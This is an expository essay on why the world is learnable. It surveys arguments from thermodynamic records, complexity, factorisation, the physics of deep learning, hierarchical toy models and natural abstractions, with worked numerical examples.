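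The philosopher Mathias Frisch objected that when a gas has spread through half of a box, its future is easier to infer than its past. The gas will soon fill the box evenly, but it could have started in the left half or in the top corner, and knowing that its entropy was low does not tell us which. Stradis thinks this objection fails because the past hypothesis specifies a particular initial macrostate, not just any state with low entropy.

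Stradis finds a different fault in Loewer's reasoning. Because the initial macrostate is so small, possible histories do bunch together as we trace them back towards it. However, the macrostates they pass through also have lower entropy, so each contains fewer microstates. Histories in a small region can still pass through many different macrostates if those macrostates are small too. The two effects work against each other, and Loewer does not show which is stronger. Loewer also points out that the present world contains many traces of the past, but Stradis considers this circular because the account has to explain those traces.

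### Three kinds of memory

In *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, Wolpert and Kipper (2024) object that Albert and Loewer's account works only for systems whose entropy is rising. We can know far more about the weather five weeks ago than about the weather five weeks from now, although the entropy of a weather system stays roughly constant. The entropy of the Earth as a whole, which contains nearly everything people have ever known about, also stays roughly constant, because the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat.

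Wolpert and Kipper define a memory as any physical system whose present state carries information about the outside world at another time. If M₀ is the memory's present state and W₁ is the state of the outside world at the other time, the mutual information I(W₁;M₀) must be large when some condition holds. They distinguish three types:

- **Type 1** needs only a condition on the memory's own present state.
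- **Type 2** needs a condition on the present state of the outside world. One example is a section of a computer's working memory. Its contents alone reveal nothing about the rest of the machine, but someone who also knows which program is running can calculate earlier or later states of the machine.
- **Type 3** is a special case of Type 1, in which the memory's present state is good evidence that it was once in a known initial state. Examples include footprints and photographic film.

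Type 2 memories work in both directions in time and do not depend on the second law. Type 3 memories depend on it in every case Wolpert and Kipper know of, because something has to put them into their initial state. For example, waves smooth a beach whatever pattern was on it, so many possible patterns become one. This lowers the entropy of the surface pattern, and the second law allows it only because the total entropy of the beach and the waves goes up. Setting every bit of a flash drive to zero likewise lowers the entropy of the drive's contents but raises the total entropy of the drive and the electronics that wipe it. Since total entropy rises towards the future, the initial state is in the past, and the memory can record only what has happened since.

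The initial state can have high entropy. Suppose a visitor to a cave finds stones on the floor that spell "Help!". The visitor infers that the stones fell from the roof and lay scattered at random until somebody moved them. A random scatter has high entropy, but it supports the inference as well as smooth sand would, because the visitor can be confident that the stones began that way.

Wolpert and Kipper argue that human memory is probably Type 3, because it concerns only the past and is often very detailed. They acknowledge that little is known about how the brain stores information, and they have not proved that a Type 3 memory of the future is impossible.

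Wolpert and Kipper also find a problem with the usual derivation of the second law from the past hypothesis. The derivation takes as given the universe's entropy both at the Big Bang and now. If someone left a town square years ago, has wandered at random since, and is now a few streets away, that person was on average slightly farther from the square yesterday. By similar reasoning, if entropy follows a random process that is symmetric in time, it may have been slightly higher just before the present than it is now. Wolpert and Kipper expect the effect to be negligible in a universe with as many particles as ours, but say that nobody has done the calculation.

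### From the initial state to a footprint

Stradis (2021), in *Memory, the Fork Asymmetry, and the Initial State*, tries to explain in two steps how the initial state leads to records. The first step explains records by the fork asymmetry, a pattern that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1956. Correlated events regularly have an earlier event, but not a later one, given which they are conditionally independent. For example, footprints and beach towels tend to occur together because strollers bring both, but once we know whether a stroller came, the towel gives us no further information about the footprint. The second step traces the asymmetry back to an initial state much like Albert and Loewer's.

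A single record can be strong evidence because it has many parts with the same cause. Suppose someone has walked across one in a thousand patches of beach, and each of 20 dents in a patch is twice as likely if someone has walked there. If the dents are independent once we know whether someone walked there, finding all 20 multiplies the odds that someone did by 2²⁰, or about a million. The odds go from 999 to 1 against to about 1,050 to 1 in favour.

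Forks also explain what a record is a record of. People infer that a person made the print, rather than a spaceship with foot-shaped landing gear (the philosopher John Earman's example), because they have learned which events usually go with such prints. Knowing that the sand was smooth beforehand does not rule out the spaceship. Albert's model has trouble with a photograph of a supernova that exploded long before anyone made the film, because the model places the ready state before the event that the record reveals.

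Records may not require any particular initial state. Fernandes (2022), in *How to explain the direction of time*, defends a version of Reichenbach's account that assumes only some facts about probability, that the universe's entropy rises over a long period, and that parts of the universe, such as a thermos of coffee or a stone tablet, become nearly isolated for a while.

Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Psychological Arrow of Time*, argue that, on current physics, the past hypothesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for the psychological arrow of time, which is our experience that time has a direction. To show that it is sufficient, one would have to derive an entropy gradient in the brain from the initial state of the universe, and then derive the experience from that gradient. They dispute both steps. Their own account reverses the order of explanation.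 It starts with two conditions on how the brain works and derives the direction of entropy increase, and the past hypothesis itself, from the psychological arrow.

If they are right, the past hypothesis doesn't explain why time seems to pass in one direction. Learning depends less on that experience than on physical traces. A thermometer's log carries information about yesterday whether or not anything experiences time, and the explanations of such traces by Wolpert and Kipper, Stradis and Fernandes do not depend on how time feels. These authors disagree about how the traces are connected to the initial state, but all of them rely on entropy that was lower in the past. (Whether present traces can justify believing in that past is a separate question.)

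### Why structure peaks between the extremes

Free energy and records would be of little use if there were little to learn. Just after the Big Bang, a few numbers for temperature, density and rate of expansion would have described the universe on a large scale. In about 10¹⁰⁰ years, when the last black holes have evaporated, the description will be even shorter. Galaxies, weather and libraries exist only between these two periods. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson credits Carroll with asking why complexity rises and then falls while entropy only rises.

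Aaronson and Carroll's standard example is a cup of coffee with cream on top. The separate layers and the final uniform mixture are easy to describe, but the swirls in between are not. Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity follows this pattern, because both are highest for the full mixture. Aaronson and colleagues therefore measure what they call apparent complexity, which is the amount of information left in the image after they blur it to remove random detail.

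They tested the idea on a simulated cup, a square grid in which every cell holds either cream or coffee. Cream fills the top half at first. At each step, the program swaps a cream cell with a neighbouring coffee cell. They estimated entropy by compressing the full grid with the program gzip and measuring the file size. To estimate complexity, they replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it, sorted the averages into "mostly coffee", "mostly cream" and "mixed", and compressed the result. The entropy estimate rose as the cup mixed, while the complexity estimate rose and then fell. Its peak was roughly proportional to the width of the grid.

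In a second version, the cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. This cup also showed a rise and fall, but the authors proved that it never becomes complex. When particles move independently, the expected amount of cream in each region depends only on its height and the time, so a short program can calculate the blurred image. With high probability, the image's complexity is at most log₂ n + log₂ t plus a constant, for a grid n cells wide after t steps. For a grid 100 cells wide after a million steps, this bound is about 27 bits plus the constant.

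The false peak came from rounding. When a cell's average was close to the boundary between two categories, tiny fluctuations moved the cell back and forth across it, which made the image harder to compress. The authors increased the number of categories to seven and adjusted cells that were only one category away from the majority in their row. This flattened the peak in the version with independent particles, but not in the version with swaps.

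Within days, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Aaronson explained that a 2009 result by Liggett implies that the version with swaps never becomes complex either. The remaining peak was probably due to rounding as well. Aaronson still defended the measure and the general idea, but called the simulation a bad example, because particles that move at random and only block each other do not produce lasting swirls. He suggested simulating a tendril of cream that wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail. About ten years later, Carroll said on his podcast that the paper was still unpublished.

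The simulation is therefore not evidence that complexity peaks in the middle. Carroll expects a photograph of real cream and coffee to make the largest file when they are half mixed. He thinks the pattern is natural but not inevitable. For the universe, the best evidence is that it was once smooth and now contains galaxies and living things, although he can't put a number on its complexity.

Any such number also depends on the amount of blurring. Aaronson and colleagues defend averaging over neighbouring cells because physical interactions are local and large features are easier to observe. They also consider sophistication, which measures the non-random information in an object without any blurring. It stays low for the simulated cup at every stage, because the simulation's short program can specify the set of likely states. The swirls in a real cup count as complex for an observer who sees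 the cup at a certain scale and can't run the laws of physics from the beginning.

Another measure they discuss, light-cone complexity, comes closer to what a learner needs. It is the mutual information between everything that could have affected a given point and everything that the point could affect. It is low in a very simple world, where there is little to know, and in a very random one, where the past doesn't help predict the future. But it is high in a fully mixed cup where only one particle moves at each step, because each state is almost a copy of the one before. Such a cup is highly predictable even though it is at equilibrium and has no large-scale structure.

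### What the laws, the beginning and the age contribute

Physical laws are the most basic source of predictability, because without them nothing observed would be a guide to anything else. A world could begin with every particle in a neat row, and so with the lowest possible entropy, but if it followed no laws, what happened next would be unrelated to that arrangement.

The low-entropy beginning supplies free energy and, on most of the accounts above, reliable traces of the past. It also supplies regularities that the laws alone do not guarantee. For example, ice can melt in a warm room only because ice and warm rooms exist, and neither would last at equilibrium. Other regularities, such as all electrons having the same charge, do not depend on the beginning in this way.

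How much there is to learn depends on the universe's age, and lower entropy does not always mean there is more to learn. Just after the Big Bang, the laws were the same and entropy was much lower than it is now, but there were no dogs, languages or market prices to generalise about.

Laws and a low-entropy start do not determine how hard learning is. They are compatible with a world where predicting anything requires knowing the state of everything else, and where no child could learn about dogs from a few examples.

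## What does it mean for the world to divide into parts, and why does that make learning cheap?

If every event depended on every other in its own way, a learner would have to see nearly every combination of circumstances before it could predict what happens next. Our world seems easier to learn, because most things depend directly on only a few others. In mathematics, this kind of division is called factorisation, which means writing a probability distribution or a function as a combination of pieces that each involve few variables. A learner needs fewer examples when the pieces are small, but only if it can find the pieces.

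### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a learner is estimating the probability of every possible pattern of wet and dry days over 20 days. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. If any pattern can have any probability, the learner has to estimate 1,048,575 probabilities, and the remaining one follows because they all add up to 1.

Now suppose each day's weather depends on the day before, but that once we know the day before, earlier days tell us nothing more. This is an example of conditional independence. Two variables X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if p(x,z|y) = p(x|y)p(z|y) for all their values. The distribution then factorises into a chain:

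p(x₁, …, x₂₀) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₂) … p(x₂₀|x₁₉).

The first piece takes one number. Each of the other 19 takes two, the chance of rain after a wet day and the chance after a dry one, so the total is 39. Day 1 can still carry information about day 20, but only through the days in between.

If the days are fully independent, 20 numbers are enough. A pairwise model lies between the chain and the unrestricted table. It lets any two days affect each other directly, but has no effects that involve three or more days at once. It needs 20 numbers for the single days and 190 for the pairs, or 210 in total.

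A learner with fewer unknowns to estimate needs fewer examples. If the learner's assumption is correct and the learner fits k numbers to n records, encoding a record using its predictions takes on average about k/(2n ln 2) more bits than using the true probabilities. This is a textbook approximation that holds when n is much larger than k. The table shows how many 20-day records the learner needs to reduce this excess to 0.01 bits per record.

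| Assumption | Numbers to estimate | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Days are independent | 20 | 1,400 |
| Chain | 39 | 2,800 |
| Pairwise effects only | 210 | 15,000 |
| None | 1,048,575 | 76 million |

The chain can be learned from relatively few records because every record is evidence about the whole chain. If wet and dry days are equally common, 1,000 records give about 500 observations for each chance of rain after a wet or a dry day, enough to estimate it to within about 2 percentage points. The learner can then give a sensible probability to a pattern it has never seen. If the learner assumes nothing about how the days are related, each record is evidence only about its own pattern, so after 1,000 records the learner knows almost nothing about 99.9 per cent of the possible patterns.

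The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald use in their reply to Wolpert, gives the same proportion. A model that stores k numbers with b bits each has 2^(kb) candidate settings. The logarithm of that count grows in proportion to k, and so does the number of examples needed for a given margin of error.

These savings depend on the assumption being roughly true. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each of the first 19 days is wet or dry, and the twentieth is wet exactly when an odd number of those days were wet (the parity rule). Any 19 of the 20 days are independent of each other, so both the chain and the pairwise model will treat all 20 as coin flips, however many records they get. Neither will predict the last day better than chance, although the rule takes one sentence to state.

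### What physics contributes

A greyscale image with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, has 256^1,000,000 possible versions. Storing a separate probability that each version shows a cat would take that many numbers. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can tell cats from dogs quite well. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) trace part of this success to physics.

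They start by rewriting probabilities. If x is the data and y is what produced them, such as a cat, they define

H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y).

Physicists call this quantity a Hamiltonian and interpret it as an energy, with likely states having low energy. Bayes' theorem then becomes

p(y|x) = e^(−[H_y(x) + μ_y]) / N(x),

where μ_y is −ln p(y) and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A network that can compute H for each category therefore needs only one more standard layer to classify the data. The logarithm also turns a product of pieces into a sum, which makes factorisation easy to see. For n variables that are each 0 or 1,

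H = h + Σ h_i x_i + Σ h_ij x_i x_j + Σ h_ijk x_i x_j x_k + …

The full sum has 2ⁿ coefficients, enough to describe any distribution. The pairwise model keeps only the terms with one or two variables.

According to Lin and colleagues, the Hamiltonians of physics tend to be simpler than this in several ways. Their example is a series of n air pressures from a microphone. If H has no terms above second order, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 501,501 for 1,000 measurements. If each pressure also interacts directly only with its neighbours in time, the count falls to 2n, or 2,000. If the same rule applies at every moment, it falls to 3: a constant, a coefficient for the square of each pressure, and a coefficient for the product of two neighbours. (The last two counts leave out linear terms, which vanish if the pressures are deviations from an average.)

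Hamiltonians in physics are typically low-order polynomials, of degree 2 to 4. One reason is that a sum of many small independent influences tends towards a bell curve (the central limit theorem), and the Hamiltonian of a bell curve is quadratic. Locality, meaning that things directly affect only what is next to them, removes most of the remaining terms, and symmetry makes many of the others equal. With low order, locality and symmetry together, the standard model of particle physics has only 32 adjustable numbers.

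Data can lose this simplicity before they reach a learner. Suppose each 20-day period has one of two hidden climates, and the days are independent once we know the climate. Describing this world takes 41 numbers, one for the climates and two for each day. But someone who records only the days will find each day correlated with all the others, and the Hamiltonian for the days alone will generally have terms of every order. Lin and colleagues also warn that discarding some variables from a simple system usually leaves a complicated distribution. In this case, a learner can fix the problem by reconstructing the missing variable, the climate. In Stradis's example, the stroller who accounts for both a footprint and a beach towel is the same kind of hidden variable.

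Averaging over small details can instead simplify a Hamiltonian. Physicists study this with renormalisation, in which they replace fine-grained variables with coarser ones and work out the new Hamiltonian. In a simple model of images that Lin and colleagues describe, the Hamiltonian's first coefficient is for brightness, the second is for how fast brightness changes across the image, and the third, fourth and later ones are for finer variations. After averaging over blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, the first is 100 times larger, the second is unchanged, the third is 100 times smaller and the fourth is 10,000 times smaller. Anyone interested only in large-scale features can therefore ignore all but the first few coefficients.

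Coarse-graining can also create new long-range interactions, but Greenspan, Berman and colleagues note that a well-defined coarse-graining scheme suppresses these at large scales (*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, 2026). Which details can be ignored depends on what is being predicted. Lin and colleagues point out that the temperature of a liquid is nearly all anyone needs to predict whether it will burn a finger, but it would be little help in predicting the path of one molecule.

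### Why layers help

Much of what we observe comes from a sequence of simple steps. In Lin and colleagues' main example, a few cosmological parameters determine how uneven the density of the early universe was. This unevenness determines the pattern of background radiation in the sky, which mixes with radio noise from our galaxy before a telescope records it. For the Planck satellite, the successive stages contained about 10, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹² numbers. Each stage depends only on the one before it, so the process is a chain like the one in the weather example, with whole datasets in place of days.

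A learner's task is usually to work backwards through the process that produced its data, from the telescope's data to the cosmological parameters or from an image to the word "cat". Lin and colleagues prove that it can do this one stage at a time without losing any more information than the process destroyed. The proof relies on conditional independence, which means that once a stage is known, the final data carry no further information about the stage before it. The learner can therefore replace the data with a summary of that stage and discard them. However, the proof does not guarantee that the summaries are easy to compute.

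A network with many layers can do one step of a calculation in each layer. Lin and colleagues use multiplication to show how many more neurons a network may need if it has fewer layers. A neuron's output follows a smooth curve that resembles a parabola near a point where it bends, so a few neurons together can approximate squares. Because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, four neurons can multiply two small numbers to any desired accuracy. A tree of these four-neuron units multiplies n numbers with about 4n neurons in log₂ n layers. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with only one hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons. For 16 numbers, that is 65,536 neurons instead of about 64.

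This result covers only networks with a single hidden layer, not those with two or three. It also applies only to continuous numbers. One neuron is enough to multiply any number of bits, because their product is 1 only if their sum equals the number of bits.

The results about rewriting probabilities, parameter counts, backward steps and the resources needed for multiplication are mathematical, so they hold in any world that meets their conditions. The claims that Hamiltonians have low order, that influences are local and that data come from a hierarchy of simple steps are observations about physics. It is even less certain that these observations extend to drawings, text and music. Lin and colleagues expect human products to be more like the natural data that inspired them than like random functions. This is plausible, but it falls well short of showing that a paragraph of English has a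 simple Hamiltonian.

### Systems that nearly come apart

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) presents a much earlier version of the idea that does not rely on particle physics and applies directly to organisms and societies. It describes many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. Each group behaves almost as if it were alone in the short run, and over the long run the groups affect each other only through their overall states.

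Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures within a room even out quickly, while differences between rooms last much longer. Suppose the building has ten rooms with ten cubicles each. If any two cubicles could exchange heat at their own rate, a full description would need 4,950 rates. If the rates within each room and between whole rooms are enough, the description needs 450 + 45 = 495. Someone who wants to predict a cubicle's temperature next week can mostly ignore the individual temperatures of the other 99 and track the ten room averages.

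Simon also gave a reason to expect this structure in things that evolve. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, are often interrupted, and whatever they are assembling falls apart when they put it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable subassemblies and then joins them. If a watch has 1,000 parts, Hora's assemblies have ten pieces each, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per finished watch and Hora about 1,170. Evolution likewise produces complex systems much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, so most of the complex systems we find should be built from them.

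The argument explains why parts should hold together on their own. It gives less reason to expect them to interact weakly once joined, since a stable part can still respond strongly to its neighbours. Weak interactions can also have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linear causation as a problem for near-decomposability. In a chaotic system, for example, a slight influence from one part can grow until it dominates another, so treating the parts as separate works only for a limited time.

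Selection may also bias the evidence. Simon suggested that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. The systems that scientists have described would then make the world look more divisible than it is.

### Functions built from small pieces

Physics and evolution both give reasons to expect systems that divide into parts. More recently, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from computation alone in *Position*. They call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a combination of simpler functions that each take at most c inputs, where c is a small constant, and the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than some fixed power of d.

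Parity is compositionally sparse, although the pairwise model can't capture it. A learner can keep a running tally that switches between "even" and "odd" on each wet day. Each update takes two inputs, the old tally and the new day, so 18 updates are enough to combine 19 days. The pieces are small because the tally is an extra variable that is not in the weather records.

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function has this form. A function is efficiently computable if a computer can calculate it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A circuit of logic gates can do the same calculation, and its size grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. A tree of two-input gates can replace any gate with more inputs. The resulting circuit is a combination of two-input functions, with few enough of them to meet the definition.

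Poggio and colleagues derived roughly how many parameters a network needs to approximate a continuous, compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within an error ε. A network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d), while a deep network whose connections match how the function is built from simpler ones needs about d × ε^(−2). With 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the network with one hidden layer may need 10²⁰ parameters, while the deep network needs 2,000.

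The claim that we live in a world of efficiently computable functions rules out most functions. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to label every string of 20 bits with a 0 or 1, and circuits of 1,000 two-input gates can compute fewer than 2^24,000 of them. But the restriction is still very weak, because it allows anything that a computer could calculate in a reasonable time. Any physical system that we can simulate efficiently is compositionally sparse, even if it violates Lin and colleagues' conditions. Finding compositional sparsity in a problem therefore doesn't tell us why that problem is easier than others that computers can solve.

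It also concerns only whether a suitable network exists. Danhofer and colleagues state that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a function can have a compact representation that no efficient method can find from examples. To know when training will succeed, researchers need a case where they know the pieces and can vary everything else.

### A toy world with parts inside parts

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built such a case, the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. It generates strings of symbols the way a grammar generates sentences. It starts from a class label, which might stand for "cat". A rule replaces the label with s symbols for large features, such as a face and a body. Further rules replace each of these with s symbols for smaller features, and so on for L levels, so the final string has d = s^L symbols. The network receives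 only the final string and must predict the label.

Every symbol has m alternative replacements, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. They choose the rules at random before generating any data and then keep them fixed. No group of symbols can come from two different parents, so the string determines the label.

Suppose there are eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight alternatives per symbol, with s = 2 and L = 3. Each string has eight symbols, and generating it takes seven choices among eight alternatives. Each class therefore has 8⁷ strings, and the whole dataset has 8⁸, or about 16.8 million.

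In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer learned the task only if the training set contained a sizeable fraction of all possible strings. Deep networks needed far fewer. With n_c classes, the number of examples that brought their error below a tenth of the error of random guessing was close to

P* = n_c × m^L.

In the example, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 strings, or about one in 4,000. For fixed m and s, P* grows as a power of string length, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially.

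Deep networks achieve this by finding synonyms, which are pairs of symbols that stand for the same larger feature. Within any given class, synonyms occur equally often. Pairs that stand for different features usually differ slightly in frequency, because the random rules use some features more in one class than in another. A learner can therefore treat pairs with matching frequencies as one symbol, which shortens the string from eight symbols to four. Repeating this reduces the string to two symbols and then to the label. When Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input, the trained networks' internal activity hardly changed from the second layer onwards.

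The formula for P* comes from comparing the differences in frequency with the random error in estimating them. A pair's frequency typically varies between classes by a proportion of about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2), where v is the number of symbols at each level. With P training examples, each combination of pair and class occurs about P/(n_c m v) times, so the proportional error is about (P/(n_c m v))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c m^L. With fewer examples, the random error is larger than the differences.

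Deep networks learn the Random Hierarchy Model from few examples, even though it can lack all three properties that other explanations of learning with many variables rely on. Those explanations assume that the data lie near a surface with few dimensions, that small changes to the input do not change the label, or that the label depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the strings can include every possible sequence, changing one symbol can change the label, and the label depends on every symbol. None of the three properties is therefore necessary for learning from few examples.

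### Finding the pieces by training

The objection that a compact representation may be hard to find holds even in this toy world. Cagnetta and colleagues made a second version in which every group of symbols, at every level, occurs equally often in every class, so no single part of the string is evidence about the label. The data still come from a hierarchy with equally small pieces, so a deep network could represent the answer just as compactly. But networks of the right depth did little better than chance, especially with more than two symbols per level, even when they trained on over 90 per cent of all possible strings. Parity is the simplest case of this version.

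The researchers also trained deep networks in what they call a lazy regime, where a network's internal features hardly change from their random starting values. These networks needed exponentially many examples, even though the data had the helpful correlations and the network's connections matched the hierarchy. Learning therefore depended on more than division into small pieces. The parts also had to give clues about the whole, and the network had to be able to build new features from them.

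A learner can do without those clues if it sees the intermediate results. If weather records included the running tally for parity, each update would have only four cases to learn, and a few records would probably cover them all. Danhofer and colleagues argue that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there are training examples for each of its pieces. They suggest that human writing often supplies such examples, because people write down their reasoning steps as well as their answers. They also conjecture that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps because this divides the problem into pieces that are easy to learn. They have not proved this, and they do not know how much intermediate information a learner needs.

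There is only limited evidence so far on whether real data resemble the learnable version of the toy world. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes. If it has three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts that learning it takes between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the researchers chose those values because they seemed reasonable, and the range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

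*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports a more direct test using diffusion models, which create images or text by gradually removing noise. If data have a hierarchy like that of the Random Hierarchy Model, the theory predicts an abrupt change at a certain point in this process. Favero found this change in experiments on both images and language. This supports the idea that natural data have parts within parts, although it does not rule out all other structures that might produce the same effect.

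For several years, the formula for deep networks was supported only by experiments and approximate calculations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep network can learn the model from about m^L examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. They train the network one layer at a time. Each layer learns to predict the label from a single group of symbols, and in doing so gives synonyms nearly the same internal representation, so the next layer can treat them as one symbol.

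The proof requires the label to be correlated with the small parts, and parts with different meanings to have distinguishable correlations with the label. It also requires that errors in one layer don't cause the next to learn false patterns. For this it relies on conditional independence, which means that once we know which group of symbols a layer is processing, any remaining variation in the layer's representation of that group is independent of the label. The only false patterns the next layer can learn from this variation are those that arise by chance in a finite sample.

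Ren and colleagues prove only that deep networks succeed. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture, though experiments support it. They also assume that the group size s is known and design the network's connections to fit it, so the network doesn't have to learn which symbols belong together. They leave open whether a network could learn the hierarchy without this grouping built in.

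## Why do human concepts fit the world?

The networks in Ren and colleagues' proof started with information about which symbols belonged together. A child has no such information about animals and has to work out, from a huge number of possible groupings, that poodles and greyhounds go together and that cats don't belong with them. Children usually manage this after a few examples. There is evidence for two explanations. One is that human concepts follow divisions that already exist in the world, and the other is that people divide the world in whatever way suits their purposes.

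### How many concepts there could be

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Yudkowsky treats a concept as a rule that accepts some things and rejects others. His example, adapted from a textbook by Tom Mitchell, is a good day for tennis. A day can be sunny, cloudy or rainy; warm or cold; humid or not; and windy to a strong or weak degree, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day. Any set of these kinds could be the good days, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts.

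A learner that gives all these concepts equal weight can't generalise, just as no learner could predict the missing output in the table of 16 functions. Yudkowsky compares it with a learner that considers only rules that fix some attributes and ignore the others, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules of this kind, or 109 with the rule that rejects every day. This learner can't represent "sunny or warm". But if the right rule is among the 109, about seven well-chosen examples are enough to find it, because each can halve the number of candidates.

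Picking one concept out of 16.8 million takes 24 bits of information, and picking one out of 109 takes 6.8. Restricting the learner to the 109 concepts therefore supplies about 17 of the 24 bits before it sees any data. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2⁴⁰ possible things, or about 1.1 trillion, and 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ possible concepts. Picking one of these concepts takes about 1.1 trillion bits, but picking one of the restricted rules takes about 64. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

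His estimate of 64 examples assumes that each one eliminates half of the remaining rules. Randomly chosen examples would not, because any given thing fits only about one in 11 million of the restricted rules, so learning that it is not an instance of the concept eliminates almost none of them. Positive examples are much more informative. After the first instance, ten more random instances are usually enough to identify the rule, because any attribute that varies among the instances can't be part of it.

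Yudkowsky proposes choosing concepts by drawing simple boundaries around dense clusters. He imagines a space with a dimension for every attribute, in which each thing is a point and similar things are close together. If a boundary does not surround a cluster, the things inside it have nothing in common beyond the features that define the boundary. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* gives the example of an invented word, "wiggin", for a person with green eyes and black hair. If the two features occur together no more often than they would by chance, and wiggins share no other features, the word neither shortens descriptions nor helps anyone make predictions. A boundary also has to be simple, because a complicated one could include only the things the learner has already seen.

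Yudkowsky admits that this is "a bit chicken-and-eggish". Nobody can measure how densely things cluster without already having some way to group observations. A learner who knew the whole probability distribution could make every prediction from it and wouldn't need boundaries. A commenter on the earlier essay raised the related problem that density depends on how one measures distance. If three numbers describe each thing, then by straight-line distance (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is, but the two are equally far away if we add up the differences along each dimension. The learner therefore needs some measure of similarity before it can find any clusters.

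### Why there are clusters

A cluster is useful for prediction when a hidden variable links many properties. Suppose an island has two equally common species, and each of 20 traits occurs in 90 per cent of one species and 10 per cent of the other. Within each species, the traits occur independently. If an animal has three traits typical of the first species, the odds are 729 to 1 that it belongs to that species, and an observer can predict each of the other 17 traits with almost 90 per cent accuracy. An observer who ignored the connection between traits would be right about each only half the time.

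The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that natural kinds are clusters of properties that some causal mechanism holds together. Dogs resemble each other because they inherit copies of the same genes, and because an animal with a random mixture of organs would not survive. Gold atoms are alike because a nucleus with 79 protons always binds electrons in the same way. Chairs are alike because people build them for bodies that bend in the same places. These mechanisms have little in common, which fits Sterkenburg and Grünwald's suspicion that no single regularity explains every successful inference.

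### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, has proposed a more general explanation that doesn't need a measure of similarity. In *The Telephone Theorem*, he compares the world to the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version that the nth player hears. The argument has four steps:

1. Each version depends only on the one before, so mutual information with the original can't increase along the line: I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ).
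2. Mutual information can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing. Whatever information remains far down the line must therefore pass from player to player almost perfectly.
4. Perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some feature of Mₙ always equals some feature of Mₙ₊₁. This feature carries all the information that remains about M₀.

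For example, suppose the message is a single bit and each player has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The first player's version carries 0.92 bits of information about the original, the tenth player's carries 0.56, and the hundredth player's only 0.013. If every player passes on the length of a message correctly but garbles its words, eventually only the length of the original survives.

Physical influences are local, so information from a distant object reaches us through many layers of matter. Someone who measures a toaster's temperature from across the room relies on a chain of air molecules. The layers can also be moments in time. In a closed box of gas, collisions soon destroy any record of where each molecule started, while the energy, volume and number of molecules stay the same. Physicists use these quantities to describe a gas.

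Wentworth builds on this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away from the system is much simpler than the system itself, that human concepts are summaries of this information, and that many different kinds of mind will arrive at approximately the same summaries. In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that short summaries must often exist because science could not work as it does without them. The success of science is reasonable evidence that such summaries exist, but it does not show that other minds would choose the same ones.

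The theorem supports a much weaker claim than the hypothesis. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, part of a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, points out that the feature in step 4 is the set of probabilities that someone who knows Mₙ should assign to each possible original. It need not be short or correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept. The theorem still holds if every player repeats the message perfectly, and in that case the "summary" is the whole message. The review therefore rejects Wentworth's occasional use of the theorem as an argument for short summaries.

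The constraint also need not hold exactly at any finite stage, as Wentworth's example of copying string shows. Someone cuts two pieces to match the length of a piece of string, throws away the original, then repeats this with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so no copy is exact. But the errors partly cancel in the average, whose variance grows by σ²/2 in the first round, σ²/4 in the second, and so on, halving each round. The total never exceeds σ², so the average of a million strings after 20 rounds is about as good a guide to the original length as one direct copy.

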